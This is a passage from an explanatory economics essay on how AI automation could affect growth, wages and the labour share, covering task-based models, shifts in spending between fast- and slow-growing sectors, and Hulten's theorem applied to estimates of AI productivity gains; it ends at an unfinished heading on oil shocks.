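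The recent fall in the US labour share is consistent with all of these models, since even those with a constant long-run share allow it to fall for decades. Wages are more informative. Acemoglu notes that wages rose in most industrial countries for much of the twentieth century while capital accumulated rapidly. US wage growth has slowed over the last four decades, however. The data model is about modern AI, so earlier wage growth is only weak evidence against it. Flat wages alongside accelerating output would be much stronger evidence in its favour.

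If machine improvement and automation had kept pace with each other, the measured productivity of capital would have been flat. In Jones and Tonetti's data it fell, so automation seems to have outpaced the improvement in machines.

New tasks probably explain much of the growth in wages if most of today's jobs consist of tasks that did not exist in 1950. Improvements in machines are the better explanation if people mostly do older tasks that have not been automated. Which explanation fits depends on how economists define a task, since flying a drone over a field could count as a new task or as a new way of inspecting crops.

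*Automation and New Tasks*, the 2019 article with the shirt example, infers the movement of tasks between people and machines from changes in labour's share of income within industries, without counting the tasks. It found that over the previous three decades automation had displaced US workers faster than before, while new tasks had appeared more slowly. This suggests that the force restoring the balance is weak or slow, but labour's share can also change for other reasons.

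Researchers could also measure how long people keep a new task before machines take it over. If that interval stays long, new tasks can keep supporting wages. If it shrinks because AI systems already have data on similar work, firms would have to create new tasks ever faster to keep people's share of tasks constant.

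## What happens if some tasks are never automated

New tasks do little for people if machines can do them almost as soon as they appear. Long-run growth and wages then depend on whether people keep any existing tasks.

### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three possibilities. They assume that σ is below 1 and that machines keep improving.

| In the long run | Growth of output per person | Capital share |
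|---|---|---|
| People keep a fixed set of tasks | falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks | falls to 0% |
| Machines do every task by some date | explosive | rises to 100% |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | could fade, stay steady or explode | could end anywhere from 0% to 100% |

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people kept such tasks forever, growth would fall to perhaps 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Owners of machines would also receive almost none of the income, because the automated tasks would become so cheap. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in the output of those tasks would cut capital's share of income from 42% to 0.3% if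 people's output stayed the same.

If machines do every task and keep improving, the growth rate rises without bound (a Type I explosion) and people's share of income disappears.

If people's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, the outcome depends on how quickly the share shrinks. With σ at 0.5 and enough capital, each halving of that share quadruples output, so a halving every 70 years gives the steady 2% growth described earlier. If the halvings take 35, 70 and 140 years and so on, growth is 4%, then 2%, then 1%, and keeps falling toward zero. If they instead take 70, 35, 23 and 17.5 years (70 divided by one, two, three and four) and so on, growth is about 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and keeps rising without limit even though people always have some tasks left. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples with explosive growth and others in which growth stays finite. It is hard to tell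 from past growth which case is right, because their simulated paths for the three cases barely differ for 75 years.

### Ordering tasks by complexity

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, relate the pace of automation to computing power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. They order tasks by complexity, which they would measure by the amount of computation a machine needs. Walking over uneven ground is easy for people, but it takes a machine far more computation than adding up numbers in a spreadsheet. In their model, machines can at any time do all the tasks below some threshold of complexity, which rises by a constant percentage a year.

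The pace of automation then depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity. In one version, the complex tasks never run out, and each doubling of the threshold automates the same fraction of those that remain. If the threshold doubles every two years and each doubling automates 2% of the remaining tasks, the pace x is 1% a year. In the other version, complexity has a maximum because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, and machines reach it at a definite date.

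Korinek and Suh don't expect new tasks to change this. They argue that a new job such as prompt engineering only recombines elementary steps that people have always done, like deciding what they want, writing it down and judging the result. Once machines can do all of these steps, they can do any job made from them.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with σ at 0.5. All four start with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income.

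| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% fewer each year, without end | grows about 2% a year | grow almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | none after 20 years | growth rises to 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | none after 5 years | reaches 18% growth sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | a rapid fall, then a long tail | grows fast, then more slowly | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

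The figures of 5 and 20 years come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who gave that range in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI. The 18% growth rate follows from assumptions about how much machines produce, how fast they wear out and how much people save, so it isn't a forecast.

Wages collapse before every task is automated because there are too few machines. In the earlier model, workers stay scarce only if capital per worker exceeds β/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks machines can do. That threshold is 9 units when machines can do 90% of tasks, 19 units at 95% and 99 units at 99%. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker. Once automation outpaces investment, a worker earns no more than a machine. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. In the scenario with a bout of automation, the economy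 eventually builds enough machines to make workers scarce again.

If people still did only 1% of tasks and capital were unlimited, a worker would earn 10,000 times as much as in an economy where machines do everything. But an endless supply of complex tasks doesn't guarantee rising wages, because investment still has to keep up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and eventually stagnate if the rate exceeds 18%.

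Scarce natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. If production needs an input that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, each additional machine eventually adds less and less output, and investment stops keeping up with automation. Korinek and Suh show that wages then always fall to what a machine earns, even if complex tasks never run out. In their simulation with 1% automation a year and 10% of income going to such an input, wages peak after about 10 years. That 10% share is rather high, since Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend.

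### When growth follows computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows forever. Producing energy, growing food and keeping order might be examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit of it stay bounded. Arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. A bottleneck in this sense need not be a weak link. Every task in a CES function counts as a bottleneck, even if σ is above 1, because a task whose amount is fixed becomes ever more valuable as output grows.

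Firms therefore eventually automate all bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task, its value would rise without limit while the cost of the computing power to do it stayed finite, so at some point using a machine would become profitable.

An example shows why output then grows with computing power. Suppose each unit of output requires one unit of each of two tasks, and neither task can replace the other (σ = 0). A machine needs one unit of computing power to do a unit of the first task and four to do a unit of the second. Ten workers can each do one unit of either task.

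Without computers, five workers do each task and output is 5. If machines can do only the first task, all ten workers do the second, and output can't exceed 10. If machines can do both tasks, five units of computing power produce one unit of output. A worker who does the second task saves four units of computing power, so the ten workers are worth 40. Writing Q for computing power, output is

Y = (Q + 40)/5,

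provided that Q is at least 10.

| Computing power | Output if machines can do only the first task | Output if they can do both | Labour share if they can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 28 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 208 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,008 | 0.4% |

The tasks in this example are the strongest possible complements, yet output has no limit once machines can do both. The same reasoning applies to any production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output. People and computers no longer do different tasks that depend on each other, so their contributions add up. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing power, and the labour share falls to zero.

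Wages do not fall to zero. Each worker in the example earns 0.8 units of output, which is what the four units of saved computing power could produce elsewhere. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this to the argument that people could have something to offer a far more capable AI, just as even ants could be worth trading with for someone whose time has other uses. But wages in the example never rise above 0.8, however much output grows. The same limit applies to people in supplementary work, because firms would replace them if they earned more than the cost of the computing power needed to do so.

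Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it. If they didn't, some of them could leave and produce for one another as they used to. In the example, the wage rises from 0.5 without computers to 0.8.

Restrepo's proof is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two comparisons have different starting points. Restrepo's economy starts without computers or any other kind of capital. Korinek and Suh's economy starts with machines that do most of the tasks and so raise the wages of the people who do the rest. After the collapse, their workers earn exactly what they would earn in an economy with no machines. Restrepo's proof therefore doesn't show that people would earn more than they do today. It also requires that workers who leave the AI economy need no land or other scarce resources, since they would have to compete with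 that economy for them.

The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If the algorithms exist but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but automation has to wait for new algorithms, people whose skills are still needed can earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when machines can do the last of their tasks.

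Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so the model doesn't determine how fast output would grow. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as the brain. The stock has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it could match eight billion brains in about eight years. However, spending on information-processing equipment has been able to grow faster than the economy because it is still less than 2% of US GDP. Once most output depends on computers, the economy can't add computing power much faster than it can produce chips and power plants.

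### Physical tasks

Physical work may be much harder to automate than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, take machines far more computation than logic or mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that this difference could preserve a share of income for workers.

Restrepo's model allows some types of task to need more computing power to automate than others, although Bara describes it as requiring the same amount for every type. The long-run result changes only if computing power stops growing or if some essential task can't be automated with any amount of it, and Bara considers both cases.

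In the finite-compute case, computing power levels off at a maximum. If automating an essential physical task would take more than that maximum, people continue to do at least part of it. Because computing power is the only source of growth in Restrepo's basic model, output then stops growing too, unless productivity improves in some other way.

In the unlimited-compute case, people keep a task only if no amount of computing power can replace them. Bara finds that the labour share settles at a constant level, such as 50%. This result requires σ between cognitive and physical work to be exactly 1, which fixes the share of spending that goes to each. If σ were below 1, the labour share would rise towards 100% and output would reach a limit, as in Jones and Tonetti's case of a fixed set of human tasks.

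It's hard to see why a physical task would require infinite computation. Bara mentions limits on energy and on how fast a robot can react, but people already do these tasks using modest amounts of energy. A very large but finite requirement is easier to defend. In Bara's example of one, an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computations, an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, or ten million times as many, and computing power grows by 22% a year. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years but only start to replace people in physical work after 92 years. Until then, workers receive half of all income. Bara puts their share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17% that year because the share declines gradually.

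The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If computing power doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has done, machines would start to replace people in physical work after about 22 years. But the example has the equivalent of only 500,000 full-time workers. A workforce 1,000 times as large would delay that date by 35 years at Bara's growth rate, or by about 8 years at the faster rate.

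### Why a task might stay with people

People may keep doing a task because machines can't do it, because automating it costs too much, or because customers want a person to do it. The models differ in which of these limits last.

| Model | Machines can't do the task | Automation costs too much | People prefer a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | lasting limit in one of the three cases | temporary | no separate treatment |
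| Korinek and Suh | some tasks always remain if complexity has no maximum | not in the basic model | lasting limit if society reserves enough tasks |
| Restrepo | ruled out by assumption | temporary for bottleneck work, possibly permanent for supplementary work | a higher computing cost |
| Bara | lasting limit even with unlimited computing power | lasting limit if computing power stops growing | no separate treatment |

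High cost alone is usually a temporary obstacle to automation, because rising wages eventually make machines profitable, as in Zeira's model. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this is true even of machines that can do all work, but the wait could be very long. If a robot costs 50 times as much as the worker it would replace, and wages grow by 2% a year, the robot becomes worthwhile after almost 200 years. If its cost also falls by 5% a year, the wait is 55 years.

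A preference for human work is harder to classify. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, for instance in an AI therapist that is always available and never tires. On this view, the preference only increases the computing power needed to automate the task. But some customers want the person as well as the result. A better machine can't satisfy someone who wants to watch people play football, so a model can treat the task as one that machines can't do.

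Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If enough of these jobs exist, wages can keep rising even after machines could do everything. They also calculate that a government limiting automation to maximize wage growth in the baseline AGI scenario would change nothing for the first 14 years. After that, it would slow automation enough to prevent the collapse in wages, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output that full automation could have produced.

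People may not always prefer humans for jobs such as judge or priest. Korinek and Suh suggest that people might stop accepting human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and that robot priests might become hard to tell from human ones.

Even if a preference for human services lasts, it need not limit growth. Trammell and Korinek note that motor vehicles and motorboats replaced horses and sailboats for most work, yet total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero. If people in a much richer economy spent a steady amount on human services, those services would provide some work without holding back the rest of the economy. They would limit growth only if people spent an ever larger share of their income on them.

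## How rising incomes shift spending toward slow-growing goods

The share of income that people spend on human services can rise for two reasons. Baumol's reason is that services become relatively expensive when machines make other goods cheap. The other is that people may want a different mix of goods as they get richer, even if relative prices don't change. Economists call such demand nonhomothetic. Under homothetic demand, a household with twice the income buys twice as much of everything.

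### The price force

Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, isolate the effect of prices. In their model every sector uses capital and labour in the same way, and only TFP growth differs between sectors. Demand is homothetic and follows a CES function, in which σ now measures how easily buyers replace one good with another. The slow sector's relative price rises by the gap in TFP growth, and its spending relative to the fast sector's grows at

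(1 − σ) × (fast TFP growth − slow TFP growth).

If the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' goods (σ) is below 1, spending and workers move to the slow-growing sector. If σ is above 1, they move to the fast-growing sector, as happened when word processors replaced typewriters.

Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in automated goods and 1% a year in human services. Spending is split equally between them at first, σ is 0.5, and labour is the only input. With continuous compounding, the relative price of services rises by 9% a year, and spending on them rises by 4.5% a year relative to spending on goods.

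| Year | Relative price of services | Services' share of spending | Growth weighted by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 61% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 15 | 79% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 90 | 90% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 8,100 | 99% | 1.1% |

The last column is the average of the 10% and 1% growth rates, weighted by spending. People still consume more goods over time, and by year 30 the output of goods has risen eightfold with less than half as many workers. If σ were 1.5, services would take only 21% of spending by then, and growth would have risen to 8.1%.

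The price force takes time to matter when the gap in productivity growth is small. In the example, a gap of one percentage point instead of nine would raise services' share only from 50% to 51% in ten years. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. They find that the shift towards slow-growing industries reduces this gain only slightly if σ is large enough or capital and labour can move freely between industries.

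Capital can raise long-run growth considerably. In Ngai and Pissarides's model, manufacturing produces the economy's machines as well as consumer goods, so progress there gives every sector more capital. Suppose manufacturing is the fast sector in the example and the capital share is one third. Capital per worker then grows by 15% a year, which adds five percentage points to growth in both sectors. Consumption growth falls from 10.5% to 7.9% after 30 years and eventually to 6%, instead of 1%. But this assumes Cobb–Douglas production in each sector. If the elasticity between capital and labour is below 1, as most estimates suggest, additional machines help services less and less, and the five-point gain shrinks.

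### How price weights change the measured growth rate

Ngai and Pissarides find that total output can grow at a constant rate while workers keep moving to slow sectors, whereas Baumol predicted that growth would fall to zero. They attribute the difference to capital. But they also measure output in units of manufactured goods, which would by itself keep growth constant. In the labour-only example, all income is wages, which buy 10% more goods every year but only 1% more services. The same economy therefore grows by 10% a year forever in units of goods and by 1% in units of services.

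Statisticians usually add up different products at their prices in some year, and the choice of year matters too.

| Prices used as weights | Growth at the start | Growth in year 30 | Rise in output over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.2-fold |
| Year 30 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5-fold |
| Each year's own | 5.5% | 2.9% | 3.4-fold |

Growth measured at year-0 prices never slows in this example. At those prices, a unit of goods counts as much as a unit of services, even though by year 30 a unit of goods costs only a fifteenth as much. Fast-growing goods therefore keep a large weight in measured growth long after they have become a small part of spending.

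Chain-weighted statistics update the weights as spending changes (the last row). Ngai and Pissarides compared their own measure of US income per person since 1929 with the published chain-weighted series and found almost no difference, because sector shares had changed slowly. With a nine-point gap, the two measures would soon diverge. In the example, output rises 2.7-fold in ten years when measured in units of goods, but only 1.6-fold with chain weights. Two forecasts of growth from AI could therefore give different growth rates even if the predicted quantities of every good were the same.

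### Demand that changes with income

To add the effect of income, start from the standard CES function. With A = 1 it can be rearranged as

α₁(X₁/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂(X₂/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) + … = 1,

where Xᵢ is now the amount of good i that people consume and Y is their real consumption. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use a nonhomothetic CES function, which raises Y to a different power for each good:

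α₁(X₁/Y^ε₁)^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂(X₂/Y^ε₂)^((σ−1)/σ) + … = 1.

If every ε equals 1, this is the standard function again. Otherwise, spending on good 1 relative to good 2 grows at

(1 − σ) × [growth of the relative price + (ε₁ − ε₂) × growth of Y].

The first term in the brackets is the price force and the second is the income force. When σ is below 1, people spend a growing share of their budget on goods with a high ε as they get richer, even if relative prices never change.

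The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which people buy more of it when their total spending rises by 1% at constant prices. In this model it equals

σ + (1 − σ) × εᵢ/(average ε),

with spending as the weights in the average. Goods with an elasticity above 1 are luxuries and those below 1 are necessities. A luxury can become a necessity as people get richer, because the average ε rises when they spend more on goods with a high ε.

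In an older model, Stone–Geary preferences, people first need a minimum quantity of some goods, such as food. This minimum becomes trivial as people get richer, so the effect of income on how they divide their spending fades. With the nonhomothetic CES function, the effect persists however rich people become, which matters for an economy that AI might make many times richer.

### What spending data show

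Comin and colleagues estimated their model on quarterly spending by US households between 1999 and 2010, and on employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries since the Second World War. They divided each economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. They estimated σ at about 0.3 for the households and 0.5 to 0.6 for the full set of countries, so the three sectors are complements.

| Estimated income elasticity | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
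|---|---|---|---|
| Average US household | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Average of the 39 countries | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Tanzania, 2000 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Netherlands, 2000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

Manufactures were a luxury in Tanzania and a necessity in the Netherlands, while services were a luxury in both. The estimated values of ε were similar for richer and poorer American households. In Indian household data, the relative sizes of the gaps between sectors were also close to the American ones. This is fairly good evidence that the effect of income on spending doesn't fade over today's range of incomes.

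Comin and colleagues attribute over 73% of the movement of workers between sectors within countries to income. This figure comes from the shift between manufacturing and services, where price changes alone account for 27% of the movement that the model predicts. Income alone accounts for 84%, and the two effects overlap. For the shift out of agriculture, prices account for 2%. In rich countries, which are more relevant to AI, prices matter somewhat more, accounting for 36% of the shift between manufacturing and services and 13% of the shift out of agriculture.

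These percentages describe the movement that the model predicts, but the model explains only 29% of the variation in sectors' employment shares around each country's average. That is still about twice as much as two rival models explain. One of them, by Boppart, gives prices and income roughly equal roles in US data. Comin and colleagues argue that it overstates the role of prices because in it buyers respond less and less to prices as the economy grows.

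Comparing quantities with spending provides a separate test. If only prices mattered and σ were below 1, services would take a rising share of spending but a falling share of the quantities people consume. In Comin and colleagues' data, services rise relative to manufacturing on both measures, and the correlation between the two is 0.87. Ngai and Pissarides cite earlier studies in which quantities changed much less than spending, which favours the price force. Both forces can operate together, so these findings do not necessarily conflict.

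### Both forces in the example

Comin and colleagues first estimate from US households that ε is 1.65 for services when it is set to 1 for manufactures. The next table adds these values to the example with 10% and 1% productivity growth, then swaps the two ε values.

| ε for services and for automated goods | Services' share in year 30 | Growth in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (price force only) | 79% | 2.9% |
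| 1.65 and 1 | 83% | 2.5% |
| 1 and 1.65 | 73% | 3.4% |
| 1 and 10 | 50% | 5.5% |

The income force makes only a modest difference here because the price force is so strong. At the start, prices raise spending on services by 4.5% a year relative to goods, and income adds about 1.3%. If productivity instead grew by 2.5% in goods and 1.5% in services, the two forces would be about equally strong. So rising incomes could have caused most structural change in the past and still matter less than prices if AI makes some goods cheap very quickly.

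In the last two rows, by contrast, richer people want the automated goods. In the third row, this preference slows the shift to services but doesn't stop it. For the shares to stay constant, the ratio of the two ε values must equal the ratio of the two productivity growth rates, which is ten. Comin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which fast-growing luxuries and slow-growing necessities can coexist in the long run. If the ratio of ε values were above ten, automated goods would take over the budget and growth would rise towards 10%. That would require a very strong preference, although the estimated ratio between services and food in US households is already about eight.

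Rising incomes slow growth only when they shift spending toward goods whose productivity grows slowly. If productivity grew by 5.5% in both sectors, an ε of 1.65 would still raise services' share to 60% after 30 years, but growth would stay at 5.5%.

### What richer people would want in an AI economy

In Struck and Velic's (2019) model of automation, demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods, which require better machines to automate. These machines stay scarce, so workers keep a substantial share of income even though automation never stops. The model behaves like one with labour-augmenting technical change, so it offers another way to reconcile automation with Uzawa's theorem.

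In *What will be scarce?*, Imas applies Comin and colleagues' model to AI and argues that richer people will want goods whose value depends on who makes them. Imas calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. In one experiment described in the essay, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21%. Imas also notes that the richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio is larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

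The experiment provides evidence that people prefer human work in art, but little evidence that they do in nursing or teaching. The spending figures are also weak evidence of such a preference, since people have to buy these services from humans as long as machines can't provide them. Rich households might spend just as much on lessons from an excellent AI tutor.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, agrees that growth models underrate demand for human services, because they usually assume homothetic demand. In its simplest example, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one:

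satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

K and L are the amounts of machine-made goods and human services per person. If L stays at 1, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Services take nearly all spending at that point because people have almost no use for more goods, even though they hardly need the services.

Trammell nevertheless expects other goods to take most of the spending. Some, such as natural beaches or uncrowded flight paths, would be scarce without employing anyone. Spending on them would hold back growth as much as a boom in live music would, but without creating the jobs. People might also lose interest in human services because these take time away from something better. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi, and Trammell expects that rich passengers wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even if it were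 free.

New goods are another reason to doubt that human services will dominate spending. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell points out that since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their budgets on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer, but the share of spending on performers is close to zero, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. Comparing rich and poor households at one date holds the list of available goods fixed, as does the nonhomothetic CES function. If AI speeds up the invention of machine-made goods, such comparisons may be of little use in predicting what people will buy later.

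Imas considers performers too narrow a test and counts nearly 50 million US jobs in the wider relational sector. But that count covers whole jobs, including any tasks in them that customers would happily leave to a machine. A better test would be what people buy when a machine offers the same service, equally good, at a lower price.

US data do not yet show which tendency is stronger. Goos and van't Klooster (2026), in *Latent changes in the labour share*, find that shifts between sectors have had little overall effect on labour's share of US income. The effect was small because large changes in consumer demand happened to offset one another. They conclude that AI need not keep lowering labour's share, since these changes might not cancel out in future.

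## How small sectors can hold back a whole supply network

How much a sector matters depends on what other firms buy from it as well as what consumers buy. Steel, electricity, legal advice and other intermediate goods make up about half the value of everything firms produce. A sector that sells little to consumers can therefore limit what many other sectors produce.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for the effect of one sector's productivity on the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, call it a cornerstone of the way economists measure productivity growth. For a small change,

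growth of total output = (the sector's sales / GDP) × growth of the sector's productivity.

If a sector's sales equal 4% of GDP and it becomes 1% more productive, GDP rises by 0.04%. With the same inputs, the sector now produces 1% more, and the extra output is worth 0.04% of GDP. Small moves of workers and materials between sectors add almost nothing, because in competitive markets each input already earns as much where it is as it would elsewhere. Economists can therefore estimate the effect of a small productivity change on GDP without knowing σ or who supplies whom.

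The rule uses sales, which count intermediate goods more than once. Suppose millers use labour to make flour worth 1, and bakers add labour worth 1 to turn the flour into bread worth 2. GDP is 2, the value of the bread, but total sales are 3. If millers and bakers both get 1% more out of all their inputs, GDP rises by 1.5%, because the bakers also need less flour per loaf. If they get 1% more out of their labour alone, GDP rises by 1%. For labour savings, each sector's weight should therefore be its labour bill divided by GDP.

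### Two estimates for AI from one formula

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) applies a version of the theorem to tasks. The gain in TFP equals the share of GDP from tasks AI will affect, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula and get a result ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
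| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Part of this for which AI will be profitable within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

In Acemoglu's version, AI affects 20% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP. It lowers costs there by 27% × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%.

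The 20% comes from a study in which GPT-4 rated how far AI could do each of 19,265 tasks from the O\*NET database. Acemoglu counts only tasks rated above 50%, and weights occupations by their total wages. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, because Acemoglu knew of no similar figure for other kinds of AI. The 27% is the average result of two experiments. In one, people using ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster, and in the other, an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% faster.

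Aghion and Bunel choose a different value for each of these inputs. For exposure, they prefer a study based on the abilities workers need rather than the tasks they do. This triples the estimate, although that study measures a share of tasks, not of GDP. They also expect AI to become profitable for more tasks as computing costs fall by 22% a year, which roughly doubles the estimate. They include a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, and use a larger figure for customer service because the gain there rose to about 25% after the first few months. Together, these last two changes raise the estimate by about half.

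Acemoglu considered falling computing costs but left them out of the main estimate, because using AI also requires programming and data, which do not get cheaper at the same rate. Acemoglu also left out the programming experiment because its task was unusually well suited to AI. Many other tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. Assuming smaller savings in such tasks lowers the estimate by about a quarter.

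Acemoglu's objection to the cost figures is reasonable, but it hardly justifies assuming that the share of profitable tasks won't grow at all over ten years. The experiments also used old systems, a tool based on GPT-3 for the programmers and ChatGPT-3.5 for the writers, and current systems are far more capable. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic used the same framework with data on how people use Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

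None of these estimates depends on σ. Omitting it matters little if workers and capital can move freely. With Aghion and Bunel's figures, AI lowers costs by 23% in tasks that account for 30% of GDP. With free movement, output then rises by 7.3% when σ is zero and by 8.1% when σ is 1. But if workers and capital can't move at all and σ is 0.1, output rises by only 3.6%.

### Why large changes break the rule

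Baqaee and Farhi compare electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so by Hulten's theorem a small fall in productivity would do the same damage in either one. But losing half of the country's electricity would surely be much worse than losing half of Walmart.

The theorem uses the sector's sales before the change, and a large change alters those sales. When σ is below 1, a sector whose output falls becomes so expensive that its share of spending rises, and each further loss reduces total output by more than the last. The theorem is exact for large changes only if sales shares stay constant, as they do when σ is 1 throughout the economy.

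Suppose a sector accounts for 2% of spending, sells only to consumers, and has a σ of 0.1 with everything else. No inputs can move. Let a be the sector's output and b the output of everything else, both starting at one. Then

Y = [0.02a⁻⁹ + 0.98b⁻⁹]^(−1/9).

| Change | Effect on total output by the simple rule | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The small sector's output falls by 1% | −0.02% | −0.02% |
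| It falls by 10% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| It falls by 25% | −0.6% | −2.4% |
| It falls by 50% | −1.4% | −24% |
| It doubles | +1.4% | +0.2% |
| Everything else grows tenfold | +855% | +54% |

When the small sector's output halves, its share of spending rises from 2% to 91%. The simple rule keeps the weight at 2%, so it leaves out nearly all of the loss. In the last row, everything else becomes ten times as plentiful while the small sector's output stays the same, and total output rises by only about half.

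Doubling the small sector's output adds very little, so good years don't make up for bad ones. Baqaee and Farhi simulated random changes in productivity in 88 US industries. Their main version assumes that workers can't change industries. In it, weak links between industries lowered average output by about 0.2% when productivity changed as much as it does in a typical year, and by 1.3% when it changed as much as it does over four years.

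### What happens when inputs can move

In the example, the small sector can't hire anyone, however high its prices rise. Baqaee and Farhi let each sector employ both specialists, who can't leave, and general workers, who can move to any sector. The next table applies this to the 2% sector, again with σ at 0.1.

| Labour that can move | Total output when the small sector's productivity halves | Total output when all other productivity grows tenfold |
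|---|---|---|
| None | −24% | 1.5-fold |
| General workers, who receive half of all wages | −2.5% | 6.9-fold |
| All | −1.9% | 8.7-fold |

If all workers can move between sectors, halving the small sector's productivity raises its share of the workforce from 2% to 3.7%, so its output falls by only 8%. When productivity grows tenfold everywhere else, the small sector's share of the workforce rises to 14%, which raises its output sevenfold with no change in its own productivity.

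The second row shows that most of the damage disappears even if many workers have to stay where they are. The sector is so small that it needs only a few additional workers, and losing them barely affects the rest of the economy.

Even with free movement, total output could rise at most 77-fold if productivity in the rest of the economy grew forever, compared with the 1.5-fold limit in the table without movement. The small sector would eventually employ almost everyone. A small sector is therefore most likely to limit growth if its output depends on something that nobody can expand quickly, such as a mineral deposit or a skill that takes many years to learn.

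Baqaee and Farhi consider immobile labour more realistic in the short run and free movement more realistic over longer periods. When they compared the simulations with US data, the version with immobile labour nearly reproduced how much industries' sales shares vary from year to year, while the shares varied too little in the version with free movement. This supports the idea that workers move slowly, but the comparison assumes that only changes in productivity affect sales shares. Changes in what consumers want could produce the same variation.

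### Why some sectors matter more than others of the same size

A sector's place in the supply network affects how easily buyers can avoid it. Consumers can respond to an energy shortage by buying goods that take less energy to produce, but this doesn't help if every good takes the same amount. The damage then depends only on how easily producers can replace energy with labour or other inputs.

In Baqaee and Farhi's simulations, oil and gas has about the same sales as retail trade, but a large fall in its productivity does far more harm than one in retail. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas directly or indirectly. The oil and gas industry also buys relatively little from other industries, so it can't raise its output much by buying more materials. Construction has larger sales than oil and gas, and a small productivity loss does more harm there, but a very large loss does more harm in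 oil and gas.

In these simulations, Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity σ at 0.9 between the goods consumers buy, 0.5 between labour and intermediate goods, and almost zero between different intermediate goods. These values come mainly from studies of short-run changes, so they may be too low for forecasts over several decades.

Firms within a sector can usually substitute for one another. If one airline fails, passengers can fly with others, but no airline can replace air traffic control. A serious weak link is therefore more likely to be a whole sector or a firm with no close competitors.

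### Oil shocks and US productivity growth

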